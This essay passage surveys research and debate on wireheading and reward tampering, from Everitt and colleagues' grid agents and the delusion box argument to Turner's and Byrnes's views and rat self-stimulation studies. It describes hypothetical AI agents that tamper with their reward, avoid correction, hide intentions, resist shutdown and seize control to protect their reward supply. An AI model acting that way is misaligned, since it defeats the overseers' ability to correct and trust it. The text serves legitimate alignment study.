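Now suppose that the wire kills its user after three days, like the lethal wire considered earlier.

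| Wire | Discount factor | Future-reward agent (wire against food) | Current-value agent (wire against food) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.9 | 100 against 10: takes it | 0 against 10: refuses |
| Kills after three days | 0.9 | 27.1 against 10: takes it | 0 against 10: refuses |
| Kills after three days | 0.99 | 29.7 against 100: refuses | 0 against 100: refuses |

The future-reward agent turns down the lethal wire only if its discount factor is above about 0.965. Even at 0.99, it would accept a wire that kept it alive for eleven days. An agent with foresight can therefore reject a dangerous wire without rejecting wireheading itself. When an intelligent animal or person turns down a dangerous drug, we can't tell from the refusal alone which kind of planner they are.

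### Judging plans by the current reward function

Engineers who want a planner to leave its reward system alone can choose the rule it uses to rank possible futures. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) traces one solution to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who ran into the problem while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. The agent simulates each possible future and scores all of it with its current reward function, including any time after it has altered that function. Ordinarily, an agent would plan to maximise the total reward given by whatever function it has at each future time.

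The paper illustrates this with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change what it is rewarded for by stepping on two switches. An ordinary reward maximiser uses the switches to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An agent that scores plans with its current reward function, and foresees that changing this function would change its later behaviour, avoids the switches, which are the equivalent of a wire. For the same reason, it also walks around the user to avoid being corrected and keeps gathering rocks.

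Everitt and colleagues describe another version that also uses the current reward function but plans as though it would control all its own future actions. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user. In the grid, it gets corrected on its way and gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted. It follows much the same rule as the ignorant agent in the 2016 paper. Indifference to self-modification was a danger there, but here it is useful because it lets people correct the agent.

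These results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent was willing to cooperate. For an agent that foresees changes in its own behaviour, Everitt and colleagues must also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will unfold. If it did, the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

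Tampering with the information that reaches the reward function is a separate problem. A self-driving car might find that a fault in its GPS receiver makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Its current reward function would score this as a success, because it receives only the false position. Everitt and colleagues count virtual reality as a real human example, since part of its purpose is to fool us about our circumstances, but they class the electrodes in rats as tampering with the reward function itself.

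One remedy for false information is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it currently observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes this and explains it with Hibbard's dogs. He couldn't see or hear them as he wrote, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged their happiness from his mental model of them. Because he wanted the dogs to be well, he had a reason to avoid any delusion that would distort his knowledge of them. The approach is difficult because a designer must describe the dogs before the agent has learned its model of the world, and then hope that something in the model matches the description. Hibbard supported the approach with two worked examples but didn't prove that it works for agents in general.

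A planner can also use the reward signal as evidence of what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter showed that this doesn't by itself prevent wireheading, because an agent that believes whatever its sensors report can fake the evidence, and it scores actions exactly as a plain reward maximiser would. They therefore restricted the agent to actions after which the rewards it expects to observe match the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about what is valuable. For example, deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't make you more confident that you'll see milk. If it does, you may have arranged to see a picture of milk instead of what is in the fridge. With this restriction, the agent uses reward to learn what to pursue and has no incentive to fake it. The proof covers an agent that acts once, and researchers still don't know how to give a real agent suitable starting beliefs.

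All of these planners learn from or respond to a reward signal, but only some of them would choose wireheading. A reward-trained system can therefore plan without ranking futures by how much reward signal they would produce, though this doesn't tell us how evolution built the brain's planner.

### The case that reward maximisers would seize their reward

For agents that do rank futures by the signal, several researchers have argued that wireheading is what we should expect. In 2011 the AI researchers Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Hibbard summarises their argument. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. If the box exists and the agent uses it, it gets a constant reward of 1, so using the box is worth at least p. Let r be the average reward, below 1, that the agent could get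 without the box in a world that contains one. In a world with no box, the agent can get at most 1. So not using the box is worth at most rp + (1 − p). Using it is better whenever

p > rp + (1 − p), which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.8, the agent needs to be about 83% sure that the box exists, and it can become surer by exploring. Hibbard notes that the argument is written formally but is not a complete proof.

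Ring and Orseau made similar arguments for an agent with a fixed goal and for one that tries to predict its next observation. The fixed goal in their model is a condition on what the agent observes, so the agent can reach it by falsifying its observations. The danger therefore extends beyond reward to any objective the agent can satisfy by changing what it sees. However, they argued that an agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use the delusion box.

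*AIXIjs* (2017) presents software that runs simplified versions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally rational agent, in small grid worlds. The agent normally searches a maze for a tile that dispenses reward. In the wireheading demonstration, the maze also contains a tile that changes the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries the largest reward the program can represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it searches normally until this tile is within six steps, then heads straight for it. After that, every action brings the maximum reward, and the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

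This demonstration illustrates the theory but barely tests it. Its designer built the agent to maximise the reward it receives and the tile to supply more reward than anything else could. The agent also seems to have had a model of what the tile did, since it headed there without having tried it. But the demonstration does show the effect of longer foresight. With the tile seven steps away, the agent appeared to be doing its intended work, and one more step of foresight was enough to reveal how it had been ranking outcomes all along.

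Bengio and colleagues make the strongest claim. Citing a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, they say that, under assumptions they call mild, the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is to tamper with the reward mechanism. As they explain it, tampering must be feasible, and the computer that stores the reward must be part of the agent's environment. To carry out the policy, a real agent would also need the means to tamper and enough intelligence to plan the tampering and its long-term consequences. The policy is optimal only as measured by reward. A craving for cookies clearly lacks the intelligence and the means. Whether it is trying to maximise reward is disputed, and a theorem about reward maximisers can't settle that.

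They compare such an agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once it has grown into a grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish from its trainer's hands. But the bear isn't wireheading, because it still eats the fish, which is what normally causes its reward. A wireheading bear would ignore the fish and look for an electrode. The analogy makes it plausible that a clever animal will stop performing tricks, but doesn't show that it will prefer the reward signal to the fish.

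### Keeping the wire connected

Bengio and colleagues expect a wireheading agent that plans far ahead to be more dangerous than the idle wirehead people often picture, which resembles a rat that presses a bar and neglects its food. An agent that maximises the sum of all future rewards has to consider everything that could interrupt them. Its operators might notice the tampering and switch it off, and its computer will need electricity and spare parts. To protect its rewards, the agent might seek control over much of the economy. Until it had a workable plan for a takeover, it would have reason to behave well and hide its intentions. An agent that expected to tamper with its reward later could therefore have a motive to deceive people and preserve itself long before it did so.

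How much reward an agent will give up to protect its supply depends heavily on its discount factor. Suppose a wire gives an agent 10 units of reward a day, with a 1% chance each day that someone disconnects it for good. The agent could instead first spend some days without reward making the supply permanently safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky wire is worth about 503 and the safe one 1,000, so the agent would go without reward for up to 68 days to secure it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky wire is worth about 92 and the safe one 100. A single day's delay would reduce the value of the safe wire to 90, so the agent would stay on the risky one.

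How the wire changes the agent's values also matters. Everitt and colleagues warn of a "survival agent" that cares only about continuing to enjoy its false rewards and may be hard to stop. They also describe milder outcomes in which the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down, but they leave open what determines the outcome. One likely factor is how the altered agent scores its own shutdown. It has a reason to defend itself if it expects its rewards to stop at shutdown, but not if it gives every future the top score, including one in which it is switched off. The *AIXIjs* agent is roughly in the latter position, since all its actions give the same reward and nobody in its maze can unplug it. A future-reward agent that plans ahead might also foresee that the wire would make it careless about shutdown, and build its defences before connecting.

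The argument that a wirehead would seek power therefore requires more assumptions than the argument that a planner would accept a wire. The planner must also care about the distant future, expect interference, and have some way to prevent it. This is a serious argument about powerful artificial agents that maximise reward, but it has little bearing on the unconscious part of a dieter. It does suggest that if such a part became a far-sighted reward maximiser, we should expect it to protect its supply of reward as well as press a button.

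### Too dumb or too smart

Tomasik suggested that wireheading might be rare at every level of intelligence, because agents may be either too dumb to know how to wirehead or smart enough to see that it would defeat their goals. He reached this view by tracing how motivation evolved, starting with the simplest animals, which have only reflexes, such as pulling away from heat. Other animals learn from reward without a model of how the world works, and can fake a reward only if they happen upon something like a drug. If the drug is common enough, evolution will eventually favour animals that don't find it very rewarding. Still other animals have beliefs about the world and can plan for their own future rewards. Some of these also care about other things, such as their children, their friends, justice or art.

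Some rewards are hard for sophisticated animals to fake because they depend on belief. An animal running from a predator can't decide to believe that it's relaxing on a beach. A person who understands how beliefs form could try to change theirs indirectly, such as by joining a cult they expect to persuade them. They could also enter an experience machine, a device from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Tomasik's version, the machine would convince them that they, their family and the world were perfectly happy. Tomasik thinks most people would refuse because the machine would serve only their own happiness and leave their children and friends without them. This wouldn't trouble them once they were inside, but they make the decision before they enter.

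Tomasik thought that whether an agent wireheads might depend on whether it evaluates an action with the utility function it has now or the one it will have afterwards. An agent that uses the later function can rewrite it to give the rewriting a high score. An agent that uses its present function sees that the rewriting would stop it from improving the world, so Tomasik thought it would refuse and also take care not to wirehead by accident. These are roughly the future-reward agent and the current-value agent, which he described informally two years before Everitt and colleagues proved their theorems.

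But being "smart enough" can't by itself explain the refusal to wirehead, because intelligence doesn't make an agent evaluate actions beforehand. Tomasik's own scheme includes animals that have a world-model and plan only for the sum of their future rewards. However intelligent such an animal was, it would see no downside to safe wireheading, because it has no other goals that wireheading could interfere with.

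Caring about others doesn't guarantee refusal either. One of Tomasik's formulas gives a parent's own happiness a weight of 1 and the happiness of each of two children a weight of 0.5. In the earlier figures, the parent's own happiness is worth 10 without the wire and 100 with it. If each child's happiness is worth 10 when the parent stays and 0 otherwise, staying totals 20 and the wire totals 100, so this loving, well-informed parent takes the wire. A parent who currently placed no value on artificial happiness would refuse. We can't tell from a formula whether real people value it.

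Tomasik said that he hadn't thought about the problem a lot and wasn't sure his conclusion was correct, and that he had heard of actual AI programs that wireheaded themselves. When he asked Schmidhuber about it in 2014, Schmidhuber replied that the AIs that didn't wirehead would be the ones to survive. That may well be true of a population over time, but it doesn't give any single agent a reason not to wirehead.

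There is also a range of intelligence between his two cases. An agent might know enough to find the wire but not enough to foresee how it would behave afterwards. Like the ignorant agent, it would have sensible values but not know that connecting the wire would stop it from acting on them. If it then wireheaded, the result would be a mistake by its own original values, and a little more intelligence would have prevented it. The four-step argument predicts the reverse, that a lack of intelligence would lead the agent to refuse.

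## Whether understanding the reward signal makes a learner want it

Everitt and colleagues could prove theorems about their planners because each planner had a ranking rule from the start. Brains and many trained programs learn much of their ranking rule from past rewards. The claim about wireheading could still be true of them, because a system whose desires come from reward might start to want the signal once it understood where those desires came from.

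### Videos, buttons and wires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks of the human brain as a reinforcement learner, debated whether understanding the reward signal makes a learner want it with a commenter in 2025. The debate was under his post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which criticises a book chapter by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Silver and Sutton expect future AI to learn mainly from its own experience, and they sketch a way to set its rewards so that it does what its users want.

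The commenter asked why a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made them feel as if they had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers. Byrnes answered that it depends on the drug. Nobody is born with a drive to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he guessed that mathematicians work on it because a solution would satisfy their curiosity and win them admiration. They might happily take a pill that would bring them both, since they would expect to solve some other important problem instead. They would refuse a false memory of the proof or a pill that only reproduced the good feeling, as they refuse cocaine. These are Byrnes's guesses, but the last one, which amounts to refusing to wirehead, seems right for most people.

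The commenter then described an agent that receives a reward whenever someone presses a red button on the wall. A really dumb agent will enjoy watching videos of a finger pressing the button, because they look just like the real thing. A smarter agent will care about the button itself. An even smarter one will realise that a wire runs from the button to its reward circuit and will start to care about the wire. The commenter doubted that anyone could engineer an agent to care about exactly the right level of reality.

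Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would play the video, get no reward and lose interest. He compared it to a jazz lover with depression who puts on some jazz, doesn't enjoy it, and probably won't bother next time. He agreed that wireheading is an attractor, meaning that an agent that tries it will want to do it again. But the agent has to decide whether to cut into the wall *before* it has tried the wire, using the value function it has at that point. If it thinks that pressing the real, working button is the best thing in the world, it will see that shorting the wire would destroy that and also stop it from caring. This is how a current-value agent reasons, although here the values came from reward. Byrnes added that the agent isn't making a factual mistake, so more intelligence wouldn't correct it.

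The agent moves from videos to the button because the video brings less reward than it expected, so the reward prediction error is negative and the video loses value. No such error moves the agent from the button to the wire. The real button brings exactly the reward the agent expected, so the error is zero and the agent's values don't change. Being intelligent enough to discover the wire doesn't give the agent a reason to change what it cares about.

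The commenter's view would be more plausible if the button were unreliable. If a loose connection meant that half of all presses brought no reward, the agent would learn to value pressing the button only when the wiring was sound, which is one step closer to valuing the reward circuit. With enough faulty connections, it might end up caring about the circuit itself. But failed predictions would have caused that change, so an unintelligent agent with bad wiring might come closer to valuing the circuit than a very intelligent agent with good wiring.

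### A planner and an editor

Byrnes had described the learning process behind this reply in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He divides a learner into two parts. One is a planner, which has a world-model and chooses whatever it most desires, but starts with no desires. The other is a simple process, which he calls a "little demon", that edits the planner's desires.

The editing process receives the reward signal and the planner's own rating of how well its desires are being met. When these numbers differ, the process changes the desires to bring the two closer together. Suppose the planner rates some situation at 10 and the reward is −5. The reward prediction error is −15, so the process has to make something less desirable. Since it doesn't understand the world or the planner's thoughts, it chooses what to change by a rule of thumb, such as picking whatever the planner is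 thinking about at that moment.

For example, a child eats candy for the first time and gets an unexpected reward while thinking about candy. This makes the idea of candy more desirable. A week later the child thinks of going to the candy store, and since this thought includes the idea of candy, it seems like a good plan. In Byrnes's account, the thought is attractive because of what happened when the child had similar thoughts before, so the child doesn't have to add up future rewards or predict how the candy will feel.

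The planner wants candy, even though the two parts together tend to get more reward over time and it's natural to describe the whole system as a reward maximiser. This is a problem for the four-step argument, because a "smarter version" of this system would presumably have a smarter planner, which would be better at getting candy. The planner's desires would change only when the editing process changed them, and that process would be as simple as before.

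However, a smarter planner can acquire new concepts, and the editing process attaches desires to concepts. In Byrnes's model, a planner with no concept of its reward signal can't want it. Once it has the concept, the process could in principle make the signal desirable, as it did with candy. But understanding the signal isn't enough, because the planner also has to be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrives.

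Byrnes distinguishes two desires that might result: a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting a higher reward signal, other things being equal, and a strong one, which is wanting that and nothing else. He thinks nearly all humans have something like the weak drive, since we like to feel good (which may not be quite the same thing), but hardly any have the strong one. An agent would have the strong drive only if the editing process had never given lasting credit to food, friends or anything else besides reward. That seems very unlikely for a creature that lived for years before it learned what a reward signal was.

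### Why the signal may get no credit

Byrnes lists three factors that affect whether a wireheading drive appears and how strong it is, one of which is timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal is unlikely to get credit because it arrives with the reward. But a person can think about the signal before it arrives. Someone who lifts a slice of pizza while thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" has that thought at the right time to get credit.

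Another factor is that some of the brain's learning systems may be biased toward simple sensory predictors, with access to sights and tastes but not to abstract ideas. For example, rats easily learn to associate a taste with nausea and a sound with an electric shock, but they don't easily learn to associate a taste with a shock or a sound with nausea. A system that can assign credit only to tastes could not assign it to a concept from a neuroscience textbook. Byrnes says he is still confused about how this works, and other parts of the brain do seem to handle abstract ideas, so this is probably the weakest of the three factors.

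The remaining factor, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. In his example, we learn early in life that candy predicts certain rewards, and much later that certain brain signals predict the same rewards.

Suppose a piece of candy gives a reward of 1, and the learner predicts reward by adding up the values of all the concepts it has in mind. After many candies, the concept "candy" has a value of 1. The learner then reads about neuroscience, and from then on it thinks about both "candy" and "signal in my brain" whenever it eats candy. The new concept starts at 0, so the prediction is 1 + 0 = 1. This matches the reward, so the error is 0 and the new concept's value stays at 0. The learner therefore doesn't come to want the signal, no matter how many times it eats candy while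 thinking about its brain.

If the learner has concepts of both candy and the reward signal from the start, and they are equally salient, the two concepts split the credit equally. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first candy produces an error of 1 and adds 0.5 to the total value, or 0.25 for each concept. The second produces an error of 0.5 and adds another 0.125 to each. Both values approach 0.5. This learner wants the signal for its own sake, but it wants candy just as much.

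Blocking also depends on the old concept being a good predictor of reward. Suppose half the candies are stale and give no reward, and the learner can somehow detect its own reward signal in time for the signal to get credit. The signal is present exactly when there is a reward, while candy is present every time. The only values that predict both outcomes correctly are 1 for the signal and 0 for candy. The learner therefore ends up wanting only the signal, although it started with an ordinary liking for candy.

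These histories lead to different decisions about a wire that the learner understands but has never tried. Suppose the wire reliably produces the same signal as a good candy:

| What the learner experienced | Value of "candy" | Value of "signal" | Plan to eat candy | Plan to use the untried wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy first, signal concept later | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both concepts from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
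| Half the candies stale, signal always detected | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third learner would choose the wire as soon as it understood what the wire did. The second would prefer candy, because candy provides both of the things it wants. But if its desire for the signal grew in proportion to the signal's strength, and the wire were ten times as strong, it would score the wire at 5 and choose it instead. So even a weak wireheading drive can make an agent wirehead if the wire is strong and the agent gives up little else. The first learner would still score the wire at 0, however strong it was.

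All three learners could have the same intelligence and the same knowledge of neuroscience. The third one's history is strange for an animal, since we don't perceive our dopamine directly and have to infer it from how we feel. It would be less strange for a program whose reward appeared on a screen it could read.

### Knowing about the wire and trying it

Trying the wire would change the values of the learner that discovered candy first, just as accidentally pressing the button did for the model-free learner. If the wire gives a reward of 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the wire's value rises from 0 to 5, while candy's stays at 1. But the learner may not have learned any new facts, since it might have already predicted the reward of 10 exactly.

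Byrnes writes that he has never taken cocaine and is confident it would give him very intense feelings, but that the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. People get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading papers about how it works. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he adds that many people avoid addictive drugs precisely because they understand them. The drug would produce a high reward, but the value function makes the decision, and it rates the plan as bad. Some people who are already addicted go further and take medication that changes how their bodies respond to the drug. Disulfiram makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, and naltrexone blocks the effect of opioids.

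How much knowing about a reward differs from experiencing it depends on how the learner is built. In Byrnes's model, the planner can also predict rewards, imagine a plan's consequences, and notice when its predicted rewards disagree with its desires. It can then adjust one to match the other. If the planner correctly predicts that the wire would give a reward of 10 and adjusts its desires to fit, a single imagined press at a learning rate of 0.5 would raise the wire's value from 0 to 5. Thinking about the wire would then have the same effect as using it. Byrnes holds that only real rewards can systematically direct the planner's desires toward particular things in the world. His experience with cocaine suggests that human brains don't learn much from imagined rewards, though an engineer could build a program that did.

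### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case against the idea that reward-trained systems want reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defined as agents that get a lot of reward and reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward of eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza and get no reward.

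In Turner's account, reward is something that happens to a learner and changes it. When you go out for pizza with friends, the reward from taking a bite strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to hang out with my friends", but it doesn't create thoughts about reward. You could come to care mainly about reward if you were already thinking about your reward circuitry as you ate. Turner noted that even then you would also be thinking about the shop and the pizza, and the reward would strengthen those thoughts too.

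Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something everyone would want. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The robot later works out that pressing the button strengthens whatever it was just doing, so if it pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again. Turner asked why the robot would want that, given that its training had strengthened thoughts about trash. The robot would also foresee that it would stop putting away trash if it became a button-presser, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

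Some mathematical theorems seem to imply the opposite, since they show that certain learning algorithms eventually arrive at the behaviour that earns the most reward. These algorithms spread value back from a reward to whatever leads to it. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a drug worth 100 that is ten steps away is therefore worth about 35 now. If nothing nearby is worth that much, the agent goes to get the drug. Turner accepted the theorems but said that their conditions don't hold in the real world. A real agent can't explore everything, because one that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

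Turner expected intelligent learners to have secondary, weaker values concerning reward, much like Byrnes's weak wireheading drive. He thought that most people, unless they were really hungry, would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If he's right, most people fail his test for pizza, at least if pleasure is close to reward. They may still pass it for their children or their work, so the answer can differ between desires in the same person.

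### What training selects for

One critic objected that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. If a system understands the world well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will tend to get more reward than "complete the task", because the two policies lead to different actions whenever the reward is slightly wrong. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Turner had anticipated a version of this objection and replied that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce a mind that wants it. For example, evolution selected for passing on genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

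Suppose a camera scores a cleaning robot in 100 rooms, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each room that looks tidy. In 95 rooms, it can do this by putting the trash in a bin. The other five have no bin, so it can earn the reward only by pushing the trash behind a sofa. A robot that wants to put trash in bins earns 95. A robot that wants reward earns 100, so the critic is right that training would favour it over the first robot. A robot that wants rooms to look tidy to the camera also earns 100. As long as the robots can't reach the scoring system, training doesn't favour the one that wants reward over the one that wants rooms to look tidy to the camera.

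Turner argued that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. This seems a good answer to the claim that training must produce reward-seekers, but it gives less support to the hope that training would produce robots that care about trash. Errors in the reward push the learner away from the intended task and toward whatever matches the reward exactly, as unreliable buttons did in the commenter's example. The commenter also pointed out that incomplete exploration protects the intended goal only if reward and task completion match almost perfectly in practice. Byrnes thought a learner could end up wanting the task, the reward, or both, and that it was hard to predict which. He said he would have made the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

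Other critics thought the essay covered too little. In 2023 Turner added a note that it concerned a kind of model-free training in which the algorithm adjusts a network's behaviour directly according to the rewards it gets. One critic complained that this leaves out humans and modern language models, and said that both optimise reward. Another pointed out that a network trained by a model-free method can learn to do model-based planning internally, so we can't infer the network's goals from the fact that its training was model-free. That seems correct, but it doesn't show that a planner inside the network would rank possible futures by reward.

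Some readers pointed out that people travel to get drugs, and that fast food is rewarding even when it isn't nutritious. Turner granted that delicious food is slight evidence for the opposing view, but said that most people don't organise their lives around it. Food is also ambiguous evidence, because someone who overeats still wants to eat, like the bear that takes the fish from its trainer.

Turner later wrote that after a talk at an AI alignment workshop he had challenged Yoshua Bengio for claiming that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers. One reader suspected that Bengio only meant that the training process *searches* for a policy with high reward. Turner disagreed, because Bengio had seemed to be talking about what trained systems would do in new situations. Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, withdrew his review because he was unsure of the technical details,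 and later reinstated it. He still thought it worth saying that reward isn't by definition the target, but added that he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and that his original review could have given the wrong impression.

By the end of 2025, Turner had given up one of his arguments. He had assumed that a learner forms its other values before it knows anything about reward, so thoughts about reward come too late to get much credit. He still thinks this is true of humans, who care about their friends long before they learn about dopamine. But language models read about reward during their initial training on text, before any reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. He says a system would prove him wrong if it tampered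 with its reward signal and chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, without being instructed to or trained on examples of reward-maximising.

### Did evolution fix what we care about?

The commenter on Byrnes's post explained differently why people refuse cocaine. The commenter argued that evolution did a great deal of learning before we were born, which left us caring about reality in a specific way, and that our own learning adds little to that. An agent that learned only from its own rewards would therefore lack this protection and would be drawn toward wireheading.

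To support this, the commenter imagined an environment in which any mistake is fatal. No individual could learn from its mistakes there, but a species could, because the individuals with the right instincts would survive. The commenter also described a choice between two buttons, one that makes a rabbit disappear and one that makes it disappear painfully. Both come with a pill that makes you forget what happened. You would feel the same afterwards whichever you pressed, yet you would have a clear preference beforehand. The commenter doubted that learning from one's own rewards could produce such a preference.

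Byrnes answered that evolution partly works *through* reward. Falling off cliffs killed our ancestors, so we evolved a fear of heights, and each person then learns from that fear how to behave near edges. He agreed that some behaviors, such as vomiting, are innate reflexes. But he thought that reward learning ordinarily makes a learner want things in the world that have tended to come just before the reward.

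Evolution probably didn't fix the objects of our concern one by one. If it had, we would expect people to insist on the real thing mainly where it mattered to their ancestors. But stamp collectors want genuine stamps rather than perfect forgeries, even though collecting stamps didn't help their ancestors survive. Our ancestors didn't encounter electrodes either, so evolution couldn't have made us avoid them specifically. It could have given us something more general, such as a tendency to attach desires to things in the world and to judge plans by our present desires. But Byrnes's model already has that tendency, and an engineer could presumably copy it without copying anything else about humans. People can also lose their indifference to a drug by taking it, which suggests that evolution didn't make the indifference permanent.

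The commenter may still be right about a lot. Evolution gave us many rewards, including company, food and the satisfaction of curiosity, so by the time we learn about reward signals we already want many other things. One of Turner's critics doubted that reward learning fully explains people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. If those come from elsewhere, our refusal to wirehead is weaker evidence about an artificial learner that has only reward. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the part of the human reward system behind concern for others works, and he doesn't claim to know how to build an AI with that concern.

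Another commenter gave the example of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to protect a secret. The commenter thought evolution may have given us something like a fixed goal that can become resistant to further change. Byrnes preferred to say that social rewards are real rewards too, and that the prisoner does whatever is most motivating on balance. That explanation fits his model, but it would also fit if the prisoner had talked, so the example doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. A better test would be a learner that had no evolved concerns, understood its own reward system, and hadn't yet tampered with it.

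### Exploration and continual training

Both sides agree that a learner is likely to want the wire once it has tried it, so it matters a lot whether it ever does. Many learning programs occasionally take random actions to discover something better. Suppose one action in a thousand is random, and one random action in a thousand touches the wire. After a million actions, the agent has about a 63% chance of having touched it, and after five million the chance is over 99%. These chances are the same whatever the agent thinks of wireheading. Turner advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

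A planner with foresight can choose where to explore, so intelligence may make a first try at wireheading less likely. But it may not prevent one. For example, a hospital patient may receive an opioid for pain without having decided to find out what opioids are like.

The effect of a first try also depends on whether the agent is still learning. If training has stopped, the wire's value stays at 0 however much reward it produces, and the agent could touch it and carry on as before. But an agent that has stopped learning might also go on enjoying videos of the button forever. Continual training corrects that mistake, but it also lets one touch of the wire change what the agent wants. Byrnes acknowledges that training has to bring an agent's desires closer to the reward to teach it anything, but he thinks a perfect match would lead to wireheading.

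A smart planner might also try to stop training from changing its desires, like the agent in the grid that avoided its user and kept gathering rocks. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his brain gradually made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects that an artificial planner would by default want to sabotage the process that edits its desires, unless training had made it approve of being edited. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI might seize its reward button to keep anyone from using it to change the AI's values. To an observer, this could look like an AI seizing the button to press it.

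## What animals and people do when they can stimulate reward directly

Turner and Byrnes both expect a learner to want direct reward stimulation once it has tried it. Rats have been stimulating their own brains through implanted electrodes since the early 1950s, and a few human patients have done the same.

### Rats at the pedal

Olds and Milner discovered partly by accident that rats will seek out electrical stimulation of the brain. Researchers at Yale had found a part of the midbrain where stimulation made animals avoid whatever triggered it. In an account reprinted in HedWeb's *James Olds*, Olds said he wanted to know whether an animal might also seek stimulation out. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The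 rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and Milner then let rats control the current themselves, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats kept pressing a lever when the only reward was a brief pulse to the septal area, a region near the middle of the brain.

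Four years later, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviewed the experiments that followed. Olds had placed a pedal where a rat would step on it whenever it looked out of the only opening in its box. Without any current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When each step sent a pulse of up to half a second into a rewarding part of the brain, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and at the most effective site it reached 7,000. At the best sites, a rat responded to its first pulse by sniffing in the corners and handling whatever was in its way until it hit the pedal again. After two or three pulses, it stopped wandering and pressed once or twice a second. The rats didn't have to understand electricity, because each found the pedal by chance, as a model-free learner would.

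Olds worried at first that the rats weren't seeking the current but had developed some kind of compulsion from being shut in a small box with it, so he made them run a maze to reach the pedal. By the end, hungry rats ran as fast for current as for food. The rats running for current took over 100 seconds on their first run of day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. A rat on its first run hadn't felt the current since the day before, so a recent pulse can't have driven it. But the rats would have improved in the same way if they had only learned a value for each turn of the maze. Testing whether they had the current in mind as an outcome would require making it unpleasant and seeing whether they still ran, as in the experiments with spoiled food.

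Another test measured how much pain the rats would accept. After every three pulses, a rat had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a pedal on the far side. Well-fed rats crossed for brain stimulation even when the shocks were strong enough to keep rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours from crossing for food. In some cases the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as hunger.

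With some electrode placements, a rat will press a lever to stimulate its own brain until it collapses. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region that helps to control hunger and other basic drives, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had first reported the effect, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had the lever for one hour or all 24, apparently because that was enough. Routtenberg and Lindy found a similar difference in 1965, when they gave rats one hour a day to choose between a lever for food and a lever for brain stimulation. Rats with hypothalamic electrodes took so little food that they starved, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating.

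Rats get enough of the current at some sites but never at others, which is hard to explain if a single system in the rat sought as much reward signal as possible. Olds reported that a rat's appetite for the current often depended on basic drives such as hunger, as its appetite for ordinary rewards does, and he thought the reward system was made up of several subsystems. An electrode may therefore imitate one kind of reward, such as food, and lose its appeal when the animal has had enough of that kind. This fits the experiment in which a shortage of salt changed only the rats' response to the salt lever.

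Bursten and Delgado (1958) reported the same effect in monkeys as in rats, in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey*.

### Mice that choose between fat and light

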